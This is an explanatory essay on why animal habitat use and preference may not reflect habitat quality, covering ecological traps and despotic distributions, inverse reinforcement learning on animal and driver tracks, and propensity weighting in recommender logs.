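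## Whether heavily used habitat is good habitat

Correcting a track for availability, distance and missing positions can at best show what an animal prefers. A manager deciding which forest to protect also needs to know whether the preferred habitat benefits the animal. Ecologists judge this by the animal's fitness, which in practice they measure by counting successful nests, young that leave the nest, or marked adults that return the following year.

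According to *Linking resource selection to population performance spatially to identify species' habitat*, a study of sage-grouse, these counts often take longer and can require individually marked animals, while records of where animals live are relatively easy to collect. Managers therefore often assume that a place with many animals is good for them. This assumption infers preference from use and then benefit from preference, and either inference can be wrong. Animals may crowd into a place because others have shut them out of a better one, or they may prefer a place that harms them.

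### Van Horne's objection

In 1983, Beatrice Van Horne warned against using population density as a shortcut for judging habitat quality. She thought biologists seldom questioned the shortcut, perhaps because checking it meant intensive work at a few sites instead of simple surveys at many. She proposed defining habitat quality by survival and reproduction as well as density. By that definition, a wood where ten pairs of birds each raise one chick is no better than a wood of the same size where five pairs each raise two, if adults survive equally well in both.

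Van Horne expected density to mislead most often where conditions change with the seasons or unpredictably between years, and where good habitat is patchy. An ecologist may count animals in a summer meadow when their survival depends on an unsurveyed wood where they spend the winter. A large population may also be left over from earlier, better years. The risk is greater for species that breed fast, use many habitats and have strong dominance hierarchies, because young animals excluded from the best habitat can accumulate in poor habitat. Van Horne argued that nobody should assume density reflects habitat quality without data on births and deaths, but did not claim that it usually misleads.

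### When crowding evens out success

In 1970 Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas introduced the *ideal free distribution*, which describes how animals would spread out if each one knew which place was best ("ideal") and could go there ("free"). The theory assumes that a place gets worse as it fills up.

Suppose two patches are the same size. In patch A each pair of birds raises 6 − 0.1n young, where n is the number of pairs there, and in patch B each pair raises 4 − 0.1n. The first 20 pairs all settle in A. By then a pair in A raises 4 young, about the same as a pair alone in B, so later arrivals divide between the two. With 50 pairs, 35 end up in A and 15 in B, and every pair raises 2.5 young, so no pair could do better by moving.

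Density ranks the patches correctly here, but success per pair is the same in both. An ecologist who compared only success per pair would conclude that A and B were equally good, although A produces more than twice as many young. The ratio of densities doesn't measure how much better A is. It is 5 to 1 with 30 pairs, 2.3 to 1 with 50 and 1.8 to 1 with 70, so a selection estimate for A would fall as the population grew, even if the patches and the birds' preferences stayed the same.

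Henslow's sparrows, which winter in longleaf pine savannas, seem to fit this pattern. Johnson, DiMiceli and colleagues (2011), in *Habitat use does not Reflect Habitat Quality for Henslow's Sparrows*, studied the birds' diet, condition and survival on ten plots over two winters. The sparrows were most numerous in the first winter after a fire and less so in the second, but neither their survival nor any of three measures of body condition differed with time since the fire.

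The paper's title is fair if quality means how well each bird does. If it means how many birds an area can support in the same condition, recently burned savanna is better habitat, and density reflects this. Equal survival is weaker evidence for the ideal free distribution than it may seem, because survival would also be equal if food were so plentiful that crowding made no difference. Removing some birds from a dense plot would help separate these explanations, since the remaining birds should do better only if crowding had been harming them. The birds' knowledge of the habitat may also have been less than ideal, because two plots with extremely high seed production had fewer sparrows than expected.

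### When some animals keep others out

Fretwell and Lucas also described an *ideal despotic distribution*, in which dominant animals defend the best places. Suppose the first 20 pairs in A hold territories, keep all others out, and raise 4 young each. The other 30 pairs have to use B, where they raise 1 each. B now has the higher density, although any pair in it would move to A if a territory became vacant. Larger fish probably affected the youngest virtual trout in the same way.

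If each pair must raise 2 young to make up for deaths, A is a *source*, which produces a surplus of birds, and B is a *sink*, where births do not replace deaths. Without newcomers from A, B's population would shrink from 30 pairs to 20. Someone who chose to protect B based on bird counts would be protecting a population that B could not sustain alone.

Three species of sparrow responded differently to density in a grassland in Maine. In *Is Density an Indicator of Breeding Success?*, Vickery, Hunter and Wells (1992) mapped territories on eight plots for three years. The site produced blueberries, and its managers mowed and burned half of it in a two-year rotation, so the vegetation changed greatly from year to year. The researchers classed plots as low density (up to 2.5 territories per 10 hectares), medium density or high density (3.5 or more), and ranked the breeding success of each territory.

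Savannah sparrows bred best at low density and worst at high density (p = 0.006). Grasshopper sparrows did best at medium density and worst at low (p = 0.033). Vesper sparrows did about equally well at all three densities. Vickery and colleagues conclude that density would have been a reasonable guide only for the vesper sparrow. This makes sense if we judge a plot by how many young it produces, because when every pair does equally well, twice as many pairs raise twice as many young.

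The researchers suggest that the best savannah sparrow territories were on small islands of excellent habitat in otherwise poor plots. For example, a 20-hectare plot might have one good hectare with room for two territories. The plot's density would be one territory per 10 hectares, which counts as low, but the good hectare would be full. Plots with many territories might have been large areas of second-rate habitat full of subordinate birds. If so, the sparrows in low-density plots did well because of good habitat rather than extra space, and their density looked low because the researchers averaged it over ground that was useless to the birds. The same problem of defining availability affects every selection estimate.

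Successful and unsuccessful territories differed in vegetation, which supports this explanation. But the territories of less successful savannah sparrows were not clearly more similar to the unoccupied parts of the plots than the territories of less successful grasshopper sparrows were. The study's p-values are also probably too small, because neighbours on a plot share the same predators, weather and mowing.

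### How often density tracks success

A single site with three species cannot show how common these mismatches are. *Avian Habitat Evaluation* (Bock and Jones, 2004) collected 109 published cases from North America and Europe, covering 67 species. Sites with more birds produced more young per bird in 72% of cases and more young per unit of land in 85%.

The second figure must be at least as high as the first, because a denser site produces more young per hectare unless lower success per bird outweighs the greater number of birds. The first figure is more surprising. If crowding had evened out success everywhere, birds at the denser site would have done better about half the time. Instead, they usually did better. This could happen if territorial birds kept some rivals out of good habitat, but not so many that it became less crowded than poor habitat.

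These figures support managers who use counts, at least for birds in the kinds of places researchers have studied. But in about 16 of the 109 cases, the denser site did not produce more young per hectare, and a manager who relied on counts could have protected the wrong one. Breeding success was lower at denser sites more often in areas disturbed by humans than in relatively natural ones, while the kind of bird and the kind of habitat did not affect how often this happened. Bock and Jones suggest that birds can misjudge landscapes that differ from those in which they evolved.

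### Cues that stop working

Ecologists call a place an *ecological trap* when animals misjudge it in this way and prefer it to better ones. An animal choosing a place can seldom observe how good it will be, so it relies on cues. Fresh leaves in spring, for example, usually mean plenty of insects later. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, define traps as poor habitat choices based on cues that used to be reliable.

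Newly hatched sea turtles find the ocean by heading for the light of the open horizon. Lights on a developed beach can lead them inland, where they are unlikely to survive. Some aquatic insects are attracted to polarised light, which streams reflect. Roads and buildings can reflect it more strongly, and *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die.

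*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) uses the example of a forest that managers spray against insects. The spray removes a bird's food, but the leaves look as green as before, so birds settle in sprayed and unsprayed forest equally often. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look even fresher, birds prefer the sprayed forest, and the trap is severe. A trap can also arise when the habitat gets no worse, since planting shrubs, for instance, might make a poor site look like a good one.

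In the two-patch example, suppose a misleading cue makes A look as good as B really is, and B look as good as A really is. The birds then settle as if B were better, although A is.

| How 50 pairs settle | Pairs in A | Pairs in B | Young per pair in A | Young per pair in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal free | 35 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Despotic | 20 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Trap | 15 | 35 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The despotic case and the trap look much alike in a survey, since both have more birds in B and more young per pair in A. But if a place in A became available, the birds would take it in the despotic case and ignore it in the trap. Creating more habitat like A would help birds kept out of A, but birds in a trap might not use the new habitat unless the manager also changed the cue.

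For this reason, Robertson and Hutto do not accept density as evidence of preference. They suggest running choice experiments or recording which sites fill first, where the dominant animals live, which sites animals return to, and how much numbers vary between years. In the despotic example, if the population grew from 30 pairs to 70, patch A would stay at 20 while patch B grew from 10 to 50, so the steadier patch, A, would be the preferred one. None of the field measures is conclusive alone. For example, young and old birds may arrive at different times for reasons unrelated to the site.

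To call a habitat an ecological trap, Robertson and Hutto required evidence that animals liked it at least as much as a better habitat and had lower fitness there. They found only a few solid examples and concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. Researchers continue to find possible traps. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish settling on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. Other apparent traps turn out to be harmless. *Increased microclimatic variation in artificial nests does not create ecological traps* found that European rollers preferred nest boxes to natural tree holes. Temperature and humidity varied more in the boxes, but breeding success did not differ significantly.

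*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that animals also underuse good habitat and avoid safe places that look dangerous.

### Preferred nest sites and successful nests

Severe traps are the extreme case, but a preference can also fail to help an animal without harming it. Chalfoun and Schmidt (2012), in *Adaptive Breeding-Habitat Selection*, reviewed field studies that compared birds' nest sites with available sites and recorded which nests succeeded. For each species in a study, they calculated the share of its preferences that were associated with higher nest success. A species that preferred tall trees and thick grass, but nested more successfully only near tall trees, would score 50%.

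The average over 93 tests was only about 20%. It was 23% for the 79 tests from North America and Europe, and close to zero for the 14 from other continents. These results are not directly comparable with the much better ones of Bock and Jones, who compared whole sites, because Chalfoun and Schmidt compared features of individual nest sites and the vegetation around them. Many of the preferences that were not associated with greater success had no detectable relationship with success at all, so they were not evidence of traps.

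When birds choose well, the benefit of their choice can also be hard to detect. Suppose 50% of nests succeed in thick cover and 30% in thin cover, and birds choose so well that 95 of 100 nests are in thick cover. The estimated difference of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 21, because only five nests are in thin cover. A researcher would probably report that the preference made no difference. Several of the reviewed papers suggest that birds had already rejected the worst sites. Chalfoun and Schmidt also found that preference and success tended to agree more in larger samples, although this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

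Experimentally changing sites can help show which habitat features matter. Chalfoun and Schmidt describe earlier work on Brewer's sparrows, which chose places with dense sagebrush and many shrubs suitable for nesting. The two features occurred together, so researchers could not tell from the birds' choices which one mattered. Of the experimental changes, only removing potential nest shrubs increased the risk of predation.

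The most common explanation for mismatches, suggested in 24 papers, was a trade-off with something else, such as warmth or access to food. Brewer's sparrows in landscapes with more shrub cover typically lost more nests to predators but raised larger young, which often have a better chance of surviving after they leave the nest. If one pair raises two young that each have a 30% chance of surviving to breed, and another raises three that each have a 20% chance, both pairs can expect 0.6 surviving young, but the second pair's habitat would rank higher in a study of nest success. Nineteen papers suggested traps, and 20 suggested that predators find nests roughly at random. With so many possible explanations, researchers can nearly always find one that fits after the fact.

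Arlt and Pärt (2007), in *Nonideal Breeding Habitat Selection*, measured preference more directly. They recorded northern wheatears at 146 territory sites on Swedish farmland over 11 years, and in two of those springs they visited every site daily to see which sites arriving males took first. Where the vegetation stayed short all season, 83% of breeding attempts succeeded and pairs raised an average of 4.0 young. Where it grew tall, the figures were 63% and 2.5. Yet males showed no preference for sites where the vegetation stayed short, and instead settled earlier at sites that bordered several other territories.

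When the males chose sites in April, they could tell little from the vegetation, because it was short at about 95% of sites and later grew tall at roughly half of these. A male could have chosen better by remembering the previous year, since 83% of sites stayed in the same category from one year to the next, but a male new to the area may have had no such memory. Arlt and Pärt do not call this a trap, because the males did not prefer the worse sites. They also leave open the possibility that neighbours bring some benefit.

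*Potential misuse of avian density as a conservation metric* (2011) points out that density and breeding success are both less useful as signs of habitat quality when birds settle near each other and group living affects predation. For example, a mediocre field full of birds might produce more young per pair than a better field with only one pair.

Some animals clearly benefit from the habitat they choose. *Northern Bobwhite roost site selection influences survival during the non-breeding season* found that these quail survived better when they chose to roost in woody cover. The study describes this as support for the ideal free distribution, but it supports only the "ideal" part, that the birds chose well. If every bird had also been free to use the best cover, crowding there should have evened out survival between the birds that used it and those that roosted elsewhere.

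### When the inferred goal is correct

Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour, and competition can make that inference wrong. An analyst who saw 20 pairs in A and 30 in B, and assumed that every pair could have entered A, would infer a preference for B of about 0.41. This is the same mistake as overlooking a door that is often shut, except that here other agents shut it. Including those agents in the transition model corrects the mistake.

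In an ecological trap, animals prefer habitat that is bad for them, so correctly inferring their preferences doesn't reveal what is good for them. Suppose an analyst tracks birds in the sprayed forest with glistening leaves, and has the right map and the right model of movement. The analyst infers a high reward for glistening leaves and correctly predicts where the birds will settle next spring. That reward is enough to forecast or imitate the birds' behaviour, but a program that used it to help them would spray more forest.

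The birds may want insects and mistake the shiny leaves for a sign of them, in which case the analyst has found the wrong goal. But a bird that wants insects and takes shiny leaves as a sign of them settles in the same place as a bird that simply likes shiny leaves. Their choices might also be the same in an unsprayed forest, because fresh leaves and insects occur together there. To infer a reward, the analyst has to assume something about the agent's beliefs, and a different assumption gives a different goal.

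Watching what the birds do after they find out about the food could help show why they chose the site. If they leave and settle elsewhere the next year, they were probably looking for insects. If they return, they may like the leaves, but they may also have found moving too difficult or, like Dawkins's battery hens, have no experience of anything better.

A bird that wants insects and knows where to find them may still not be doing what is best for it. The richest feeding ground may also have the most predators, and a taste for insects that served the bird's ancestors well may harm it in a new landscape. Ecologists can discover this because they have evidence beyond the tracking data, such as which nests failed and which adults came back. Someone who infers a reward from a person's behaviour also needs outside evidence. There is no obvious equivalent of counting fledglings, but one possibility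 is to ask people whether they were satisfied with how they spent their time. For an AI agent, it is not yet clear what would count as a benefit or how to measure it.

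## Rewards inferred from recorded journeys

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to the recorded journeys of birds, fish, mice, herders and drivers. Most check the result by predicting journeys, or parts of journeys, that they held back when fitting the model. This tests how well the model forecasts movement, but it is a weak test of the reward because several rewards can produce the same journeys. For example, if a locked gate keeps an agent out of a field, the model may infer that the field has a low reward, and its predictions will stay accurate for as long as the gate stays locked. To test the reward itself, researchers have to know the true reward, as they do in a simulation, or change what the agent can reach and see whether the predictions still hold.

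### Gaps in seabird tracks

Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used the method to fill gaps in the GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters. They learned a reward from the recorded tracks and then found the most likely route across each gap. Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories*, describe the movement model, in which the bird moves to one of eight neighbouring grid cells at every step and the state includes both position and time. Including time matters because seabirds often take indirect routes. If a gap lasts ten hours and the direct flight takes four, the reward determines where the model places the bird for the other six. Without time in the state, the model tends to predict a direct flight across the gap.

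The grid imposes assumptions about movement, although Hirakawa and colleagues list among the method's advantages that it needs none about the distribution of movements or about restrictions in the landscape. In the model, the bird covers one cell per step regardless of the wind, and it has no action for resting on the water. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the grid also biases the model toward diagonal steps, because a diagonal step covers 1.4 times the distance of a straight one for the same reward. They correct this by dividing the reward by the length of the step. That works if the reward is positive, but if it is negative, the division reduces the penalty for diagonal steps and strengthens the bias.

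Ogawa and colleagues compared several methods on the same task, using 43 tracks for training and 10 for testing. They measured the average distance from points on each filled-in route to the nearest points on the real one, then did the same from the real route to the filled-in one, and took the larger average as the error. Straight lines had an error of 12.20, the 2018 method 5.33, and a version without time 5.80. Their own version had an error of 5.13 when it drew each move at random from the policy instead of always taking the most likely one.

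Inverse reinforcement learning therefore more than halved the error. Its versions differed too little in error to be ranked on ten tracks, since the standard deviation between tracks was at least 2.6. Those versions used different formulas for the reward, so the test also provides little evidence about which reward is right. In principle, potential shaping could also change the reward without changing any of the filled-in routes.

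### A lion treated as a rolling ball

*Learning from lions* (Cobb, Markham and Roberts, 2017) assumed that an animal moves like a ball on a landscape of hills and hollows, where attractive places pull on it and change its velocity. The method does not need a grid of states and actions. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the GPS positions, calculated the acceleration along it, and looked for places where the accelerations pointed inwards (attractors) or outwards (repellers). In a simulation with four agents that moved exactly as the model assumes, the method tracked two attractors whose strength changed over time.

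They then applied it to 200 positions from one lion in southern Zimbabwe, recorded over 11 days and 16 hours. The method used no information about waterholes, but at some times its attractors overlapped with known waterholes. When the results were averaged over the whole period, strong attractors lay close to the two waterholes that the lion visited most often.

A simple map of the lion's visits would presumably have shown the same two. The comparison also does not show what the lion wanted there, since a waterhole attracts prey and supplies water. Cobb and colleagues suggest adding the positions of prey and other lions.

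The physics is also doubtful. A ball speeds up as it enters a hollow and slows down as it leaves. A lion that walks to a waterhole, stops to drink and walks on slows down and then speeds up, like a ball crossing a hill, so the model should label that waterhole a repeller. To produce an attractor, the lion would have to circle the water or keep turning back towards it. The positions were recorded about 84 minutes apart on average, which is long enough for a lion to set off, arrive and lie down, so the track contains little information about its real accelerations.

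### Guppies and the cost of turning

Schafer and colleagues recovered the true costs in their simulation of flocking agents, but when they studied real guppies, they had no known costs to check their results against. They used films of 26 groups of ten fish. Each group started in one corner of a square tank, with a shaded shelter in the opposite corner. The recordings lasted between 2 and 28.5 seconds and ended when the first fish reached the shelter. A fish's state consisted of the angle between its heading and the group's average heading, and the angle between its heading and the direction of the shelter. Dividing each angle into 36 bins gave 1,296 states.

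The researchers concluded that the guppies valued moving with the group more than heading for shelter. Their first analysis used uniform passive dynamics, meaning that a fish with no preferences would be equally likely to move from any state to any other. The passive dynamics therefore cancel out of the formula for the best policy, and the probability of moving to a state depends only on that state's value. Because the analysis also used no discounting, the best-fitting value of a state is the logarithm of how often fish moved into it, apart from statistical smoothing and a constant. The inferred reward is the same, because the average selection weight within reach is equal everywhere. The procedure therefore returns a map of use. It shows that the fish were lined up with each other more often than with the shelter, which may or may not be what they preferred.

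The films ran at ten frames a second, and a guppy swimming with its group in one frame will usually still be with it in the next, whether or not it cares about company. Schafer and colleagues tried a second set of passive dynamics, a random walk with a standard deviation of 90° per frame, and got similar results. But under that assumption, an indifferent fish would change each angle by more than 10° in about nine frames out of ten. Both versions make turning far too easy, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold under a realistic limit on turning. Schafer and colleagues recommend estimating the passive dynamics jointly with the costs, much as integrated step selection does with the movement kernel.

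The square tank may also explain why the fish seemed to prefer having the shelter about 45° to their right instead of straight ahead. Many of them first swam across to the left. A fish that leaves one corner along a wall has the opposite corner 45° to one side, so the apparent preference may only be the angle between the wall and the diagonal.

### Mice that drink and go home

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Ashwood, Jha and Pillow used a model in which an animal's goals can change during a journey. Their data came from an earlier experiment with 20 mice in a dark maze of 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty and had a water port at one dead end. The other ten had free access to water beforehand and no port in the maze. At each point a mouse could stay, turn left, turn right or go back, so the researchers knew exactly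 where each move would lead.

The reward at time t is a sum of a few fixed maps, each with a weight that changes slowly:

r(s, t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Here u₁ might give a high reward to the water port and u₂ to the home cage. In a small simulated maze, the method recovered both maps and their changing weights from 160 tracks. For the thirsty mice, it found a "water" map whose weight started high and a "home" map whose weight overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave a low reward to home and higher rewards to much of the maze. The model predicted held-out journeys much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

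Comparing the two groups of mice provides a check that most studies lack. The inferred reward at the port's location was high for the thirsty mice and about average for the mice that had no port there. But the groups differed in both thirst and access to water, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Moving the port would be a harder test, because the model learns a separate reward for each location and would still predict that thirsty mice would go to the old one.

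Ashwood and colleagues suggest that water attracted the mice less as they became satiated and tired. A simpler explanation is that the mouse may have had one unchanging plan, to drink and then go home. The maze is a branching tree in which every dead end is six moves from the first junction, so a mouse passing one junction a second would reach the port in about six seconds, around the time the weights cross. A fixed reward could represent this plan if the model included a state that recorded whether the mouse had drunk. The model has no such state, and it also assumes that the mouse plans at each moment as if its current goals will last forever, so it can produce the trip home only through a change in the weights.

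Each group of mice made more than a thousand journeys, and the researchers also used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar ones from each group. They had to do this because the weights have to follow the same course on every journey. The result therefore describes one common kind of journey, not everything the mice wanted that night.

### Storks, herders and unequal opportunities

Animals may also differ from each other. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) analysed 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. Its model groups journeys by reward and, separately, by level of randomness. In a model that assumed equal randomness, more erratic choices would look like weaker preferences.

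In simulations where the true rewards were known, models that allowed for both kinds of difference recovered them better. For the storks, the researchers could only compare how well models fitted the tracks, with a penalty for complexity. The best model had four rewards and three levels of randomness. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated south-west, and older birds to one that tended to stay in the north.

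Zhu and colleagues describe this as an age difference in preferences, but one explanation they offer is that older, dominant birds secure the local food and younger ones have to leave. In that case, young and old storks could have the same preferences. The model assumes that all the birds share the same environment, so a difference in access to food can only appear as a difference in reward. The estimates of randomness have a similar problem. Birds with more random movements tended to be further ahead on the route, which the researchers link to leading birds searching for rising air while the others follow. If so, their turns had a purpose, but a model whose state leaves out rising air would treat them as noise.

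Herders in East Africa face changes in resource availability large enough to test such a model. In 2015 Stefano Ermon and colleagues inferred the preferences of migratory herders in Ethiopia from three years of movement data and from satellite and survey data. They wanted to simulate what herders would do if droughts, new policies or climate change altered their access to resources. Their model described the observed movements considerably better than the alternatives, which is encouraging but does not show that it can predict behavior when access changes. For example, a herder may walk past a well because the water is poor or because another group controls it, and these explanations predict different routes only once the well is open to everyone.

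### What the Google Maps gain measures

The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is a model of the routes people choose in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted it to 110 million trips. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn that always leads to the same next segment. Every segment has a negative reward, and the best route is the one with the highest total reward. Part of a segment's reward comes from features such as predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and surface. The rest is an adjustment specific to that segment, and these adjustments make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

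The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", the share of trips in which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For car trips worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16%. The baseline was the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24% gain is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, because worldwide data on two-wheelers were not available.

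An exact match is a strict standard for car trips, which average 100 segments, because one different turn counts as a failure. The overlap between the recommended and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69% to 72% for cars worldwide. Both measures show how closely the model reproduced what people did, not whether the new routes were faster or safer or whether drivers liked them more.

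The results from the nine cities show where the gain came from:

| How the model values roads | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network and segment adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

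For cars, learning from road features improved on the hand-tuned version by 3.5 percentage points, and the segment adjustments added another 4.0. More than half of the gain came from parameters specific to individual road segments. These can help predict next week's trips along the same street, but they contain no information about a street that has not been built. The test trips came from the same two-week period and road network as the training trips, conditions in which such parameters work well.

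### The gate in Nottingham

Some segment adjustments corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a segment as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment. A third segment, in Syracuse, had a gate that was closed only occasionally. Barnes and colleagues chose the Spokane and Syracuse examples because their adjustments were among the largest in those regions, so these examples do not show that most adjustments correct errors.

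These corrections are useful for navigation, where it hardly matters whether they go into the map or the reward, but it is a mistake to treat them as drivers' preferences. Drivers do not especially like the Nottingham gate, and those in Spokane avoided the posts because a car could not get past them. If the city removed the posts, the model would still route around that segment until it had new data. In Syracuse, a single fixed adjustment averages over days when the gate is open and days when it is closed, so it is wrong for both.

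The people who made these trips were also using the app's navigation, which had already suggested a route. Suppose two routes are equally good, the app always suggests the first, and 90% of drivers follow it. An analyst who ignored the suggestion would infer a preference of ln 9, or about 2.2, for the first route. Tran and colleagues make the general criticism that a platform influenced which routes the researchers observed. Drivers may also have had information that the model lacked. The model's travel times came from historical traffic, so drivers who avoided a jam on an unusual day could have appeared to dislike the road.

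An ecologist would ask whether the estimates held in other landscapes. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, fitted a separate model to each, and found that models did worse outside their own region. They attribute this to local preferences, but local differences in road layout, map errors or traffic could equally explain it. An animal's selection estimate can likewise change with the availability of habitats even when its preferences stay the same.

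### Which routes count as alternatives

An older way to study route choice is to list some possible routes for each trip and estimate why the driver chose one over the others. Tran and colleagues warn that this can bias the estimates unless the analyst accounts for how the routes were selected for the list. Suppose there are 10 fast routes and 90 slow ones between two towns, and drivers choose among all 100 at random, so 90% of trips are slow. If the analyst compares each chosen route with one random route of the other kind, the slow route is the chosen one in nine out of ten comparisons, which looks like a preference for slow routes of 2.2 (the natural log of 9). Ecologists would recognise this error as ignoring availability. Any particular fast route was nine times as likely to be drawn for comparison as any particular slow one, and correcting for this brings the estimate back to zero.

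Overlapping routes cause a related problem. Suppose half of the drivers take a motorway and half take a coast road, and the list includes two versions of the motorway route that differ only in the last exit. If the motorway drivers split evenly between them, each version gets 25% of the trips. A model that treats the three routes as unrelated would infer that drivers prefer the coast road to either version by ln 2, or 0.69, although they are indifferent between the motorway and the coast. Route researchers have several corrections for this overlap.

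A short list can also leave out the route that the driver took. Barnes and colleagues considered learning to rank the five or so routes that Google's routing service normally returns, which would have been much easier to compute, but the driver's actual route was often not among them. Their model instead builds a route one turn at a time, so it allows every route through the road network. The analyst no longer needs a list but still has to specify which roads are open, and the map can be wrong about that, as it was with the Nottingham gate.

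Even an accurate map may not match what drivers believe. Suppose a shortcut saves five minutes, half of the drivers know about it, and 80% of those who know about it take it, so 40% of all drivers use it. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows about the shortcut would conclude that drivers prefer the longer route by 0.41 in log-odds, whereas those who know both routes prefer the shortcut by 1.39. The estimated value of saving time would have the wrong sign because the analyst counted drivers who didn't know about the shortcut as having rejected it.

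### Six reasons to avoid a toll

Tran and colleagues illustrate the broader problem with a parent who has to drop a child at school, get to work, and perhaps buy groceries on the way home. After the city introduces a toll, the parent's recorded route no longer includes the tolled road. The parent may object to the price, need to meet the school deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, or not know about a better route. Other drivers' responses to the toll may have changed the traffic, or the GPS may have missed part of the trip. A sufficiently flexible reward can reproduce the new route under any of these explanations. Similarly, someone who seems to like staying at home may be there because no one else can look after the children.

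Tran and colleagues advise keeping limits out of the reward wherever possible. If a road is closed, the model should remove that turn from the driver's options instead of giving it a large penalty, because with a finite penalty the model could still choose the closed road. Limits that accumulate over a day, such as money spent or battery charge used, can go into the state. Personal limits are harder to handle because, they note, journeys alone provide only weak evidence for separating an unknown constraint from an unknown reward. They suggest using regulations, opening hours, or surveys that ask people which options they had.

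They also recommend testing the model against a real change, by fitting it before the city introduces a toll or closes a road and then predicting the routes people take afterwards without refitting. The review found little evidence of this kind. A study of taxis in Shanghai predicted trips to destinations left out of the training data, which is harder than predicting more trips to familiar places. But this doesn't test whether the model can predict how drivers respond to changes in roads, prices or closures.

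## What viewing and clicking records say about preference

A streaming service can change what people can reach each time they open the app. Suppose it shows film X 900 times and people watch it 90 times, and shows film Y 100 times and people watch it 30 times. Going by the raw counts, people prefer X by three to one. But they watched X only 10% of the times it was shown and Y 30%, so they prefer Y by three to one if preference is measured by rate.

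An ecologist would treat this log as a record of use. X has 75% of the views but 90% of the *exposure* (the occasions when the service showed a film), so its ratio of use to availability is 0.83. Y's ratio is 2.5.

The rates are better than the counts, but each covers only the people who were shown that film, and a recommender (the program that decides what to show) does not pick them at random. Suppose the service has 1,000 users and showed Y only to the 100 who like horror. If just 5% of the other 900 would watch Y, showing it to everyone would produce 75 views, 30 from the horror fans and 45 from the rest. If 10% of all users would watch X, showing it to everyone would produce 100 views. X would therefore attract more viewers overall, even though the horror fans prefer Y.

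### Weighting by the chance of exposure

To estimate Y's overall appeal, the service has to show it to some users who aren't horror fans. Suppose it shows Y to all 100 fans and to a random fifth of the other 900 users. It gets 30 views from the fans and 9 from the rest, a rate of 14%, although the rate among all users would be 7.5%. The service can correct for this by counting each of those 9 views five times, because users who aren't fans had a one in five chance of being shown the film. The total is then 30 + 45 = 75 views, which is 7.5% of the 1,000 users.

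This method is called *inverse-propensity weighting*, and the propensity is the chance that a given response gets into the log. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommenders. If y is a user's response to an item, p is its propensity and N is the number of user–item pairs, the estimated average response is

(1/N) × (the sum of y/p over the recorded pairs).

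The estimate is correct on average because a response with propensity p appears in the log a fraction p of the time and is given weight 1/p when it does. Ecologists use the same weighting to correct for GPS collars that fail more often in forest than in meadow.

Users also affect what the log contains, because they mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Suppose someone would give five stars to half of all films and one star to the rest, but rates 50% of the films they would like and 5% of the others. Their recorded ratings average 4.6 stars, although their average over all films would be 3. If the analyst knows both percentages, weighting the ratings corrects the estimate to 3.

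Schnabel and colleagues tested their recommender on randomly chosen items, because ratings held back from the same log would have the same bias and would not reveal this problem. They trained it on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, then compared its predictions with ratings from 5,400 users who had each rated ten random songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 people browsed an online shop for a coat and then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09.

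The larger improvement, for songs, relied partly on data from outside the log, because the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities. For coats, they estimated propensities from characteristics such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. That approach fails if something missing from the data, such as a friend's recommendation, affects both what people look at and what they like.

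Underestimating a small propensity can do much more harm than overestimating it. If the true chance of exposure is 1%, each view should count 100 times. An estimate of 10% would make each view count only 10 times, but an estimate of 0.1% would make it count 1,000 times, so a few chance views could dominate the results. Analysts therefore often limit the largest weights, accepting some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate.

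### Items that nobody saw

Weighting cannot help with a film that the service never showed, because its propensity is zero and the log has no responses to weight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the standard estimate leaves out the responses people would have given to such items, in effect scoring each one as zero, however large the log is.

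Whether a score of zero is good or bad depends on the scale. If a watched film scores 1 and an ignored one 0, an unseen film Z with a score of zero looks as bad as an ignored film. If a watched film scores 0 and an ignored one −1, Z looks as good as a watched film, and a recommender trained on the log may show it to everyone. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues that uses a scale of the second kind, a recommender whose true score is −0.7 can look as good as one that scores −0.1 if it chooses unseen items at least 60% of the time.

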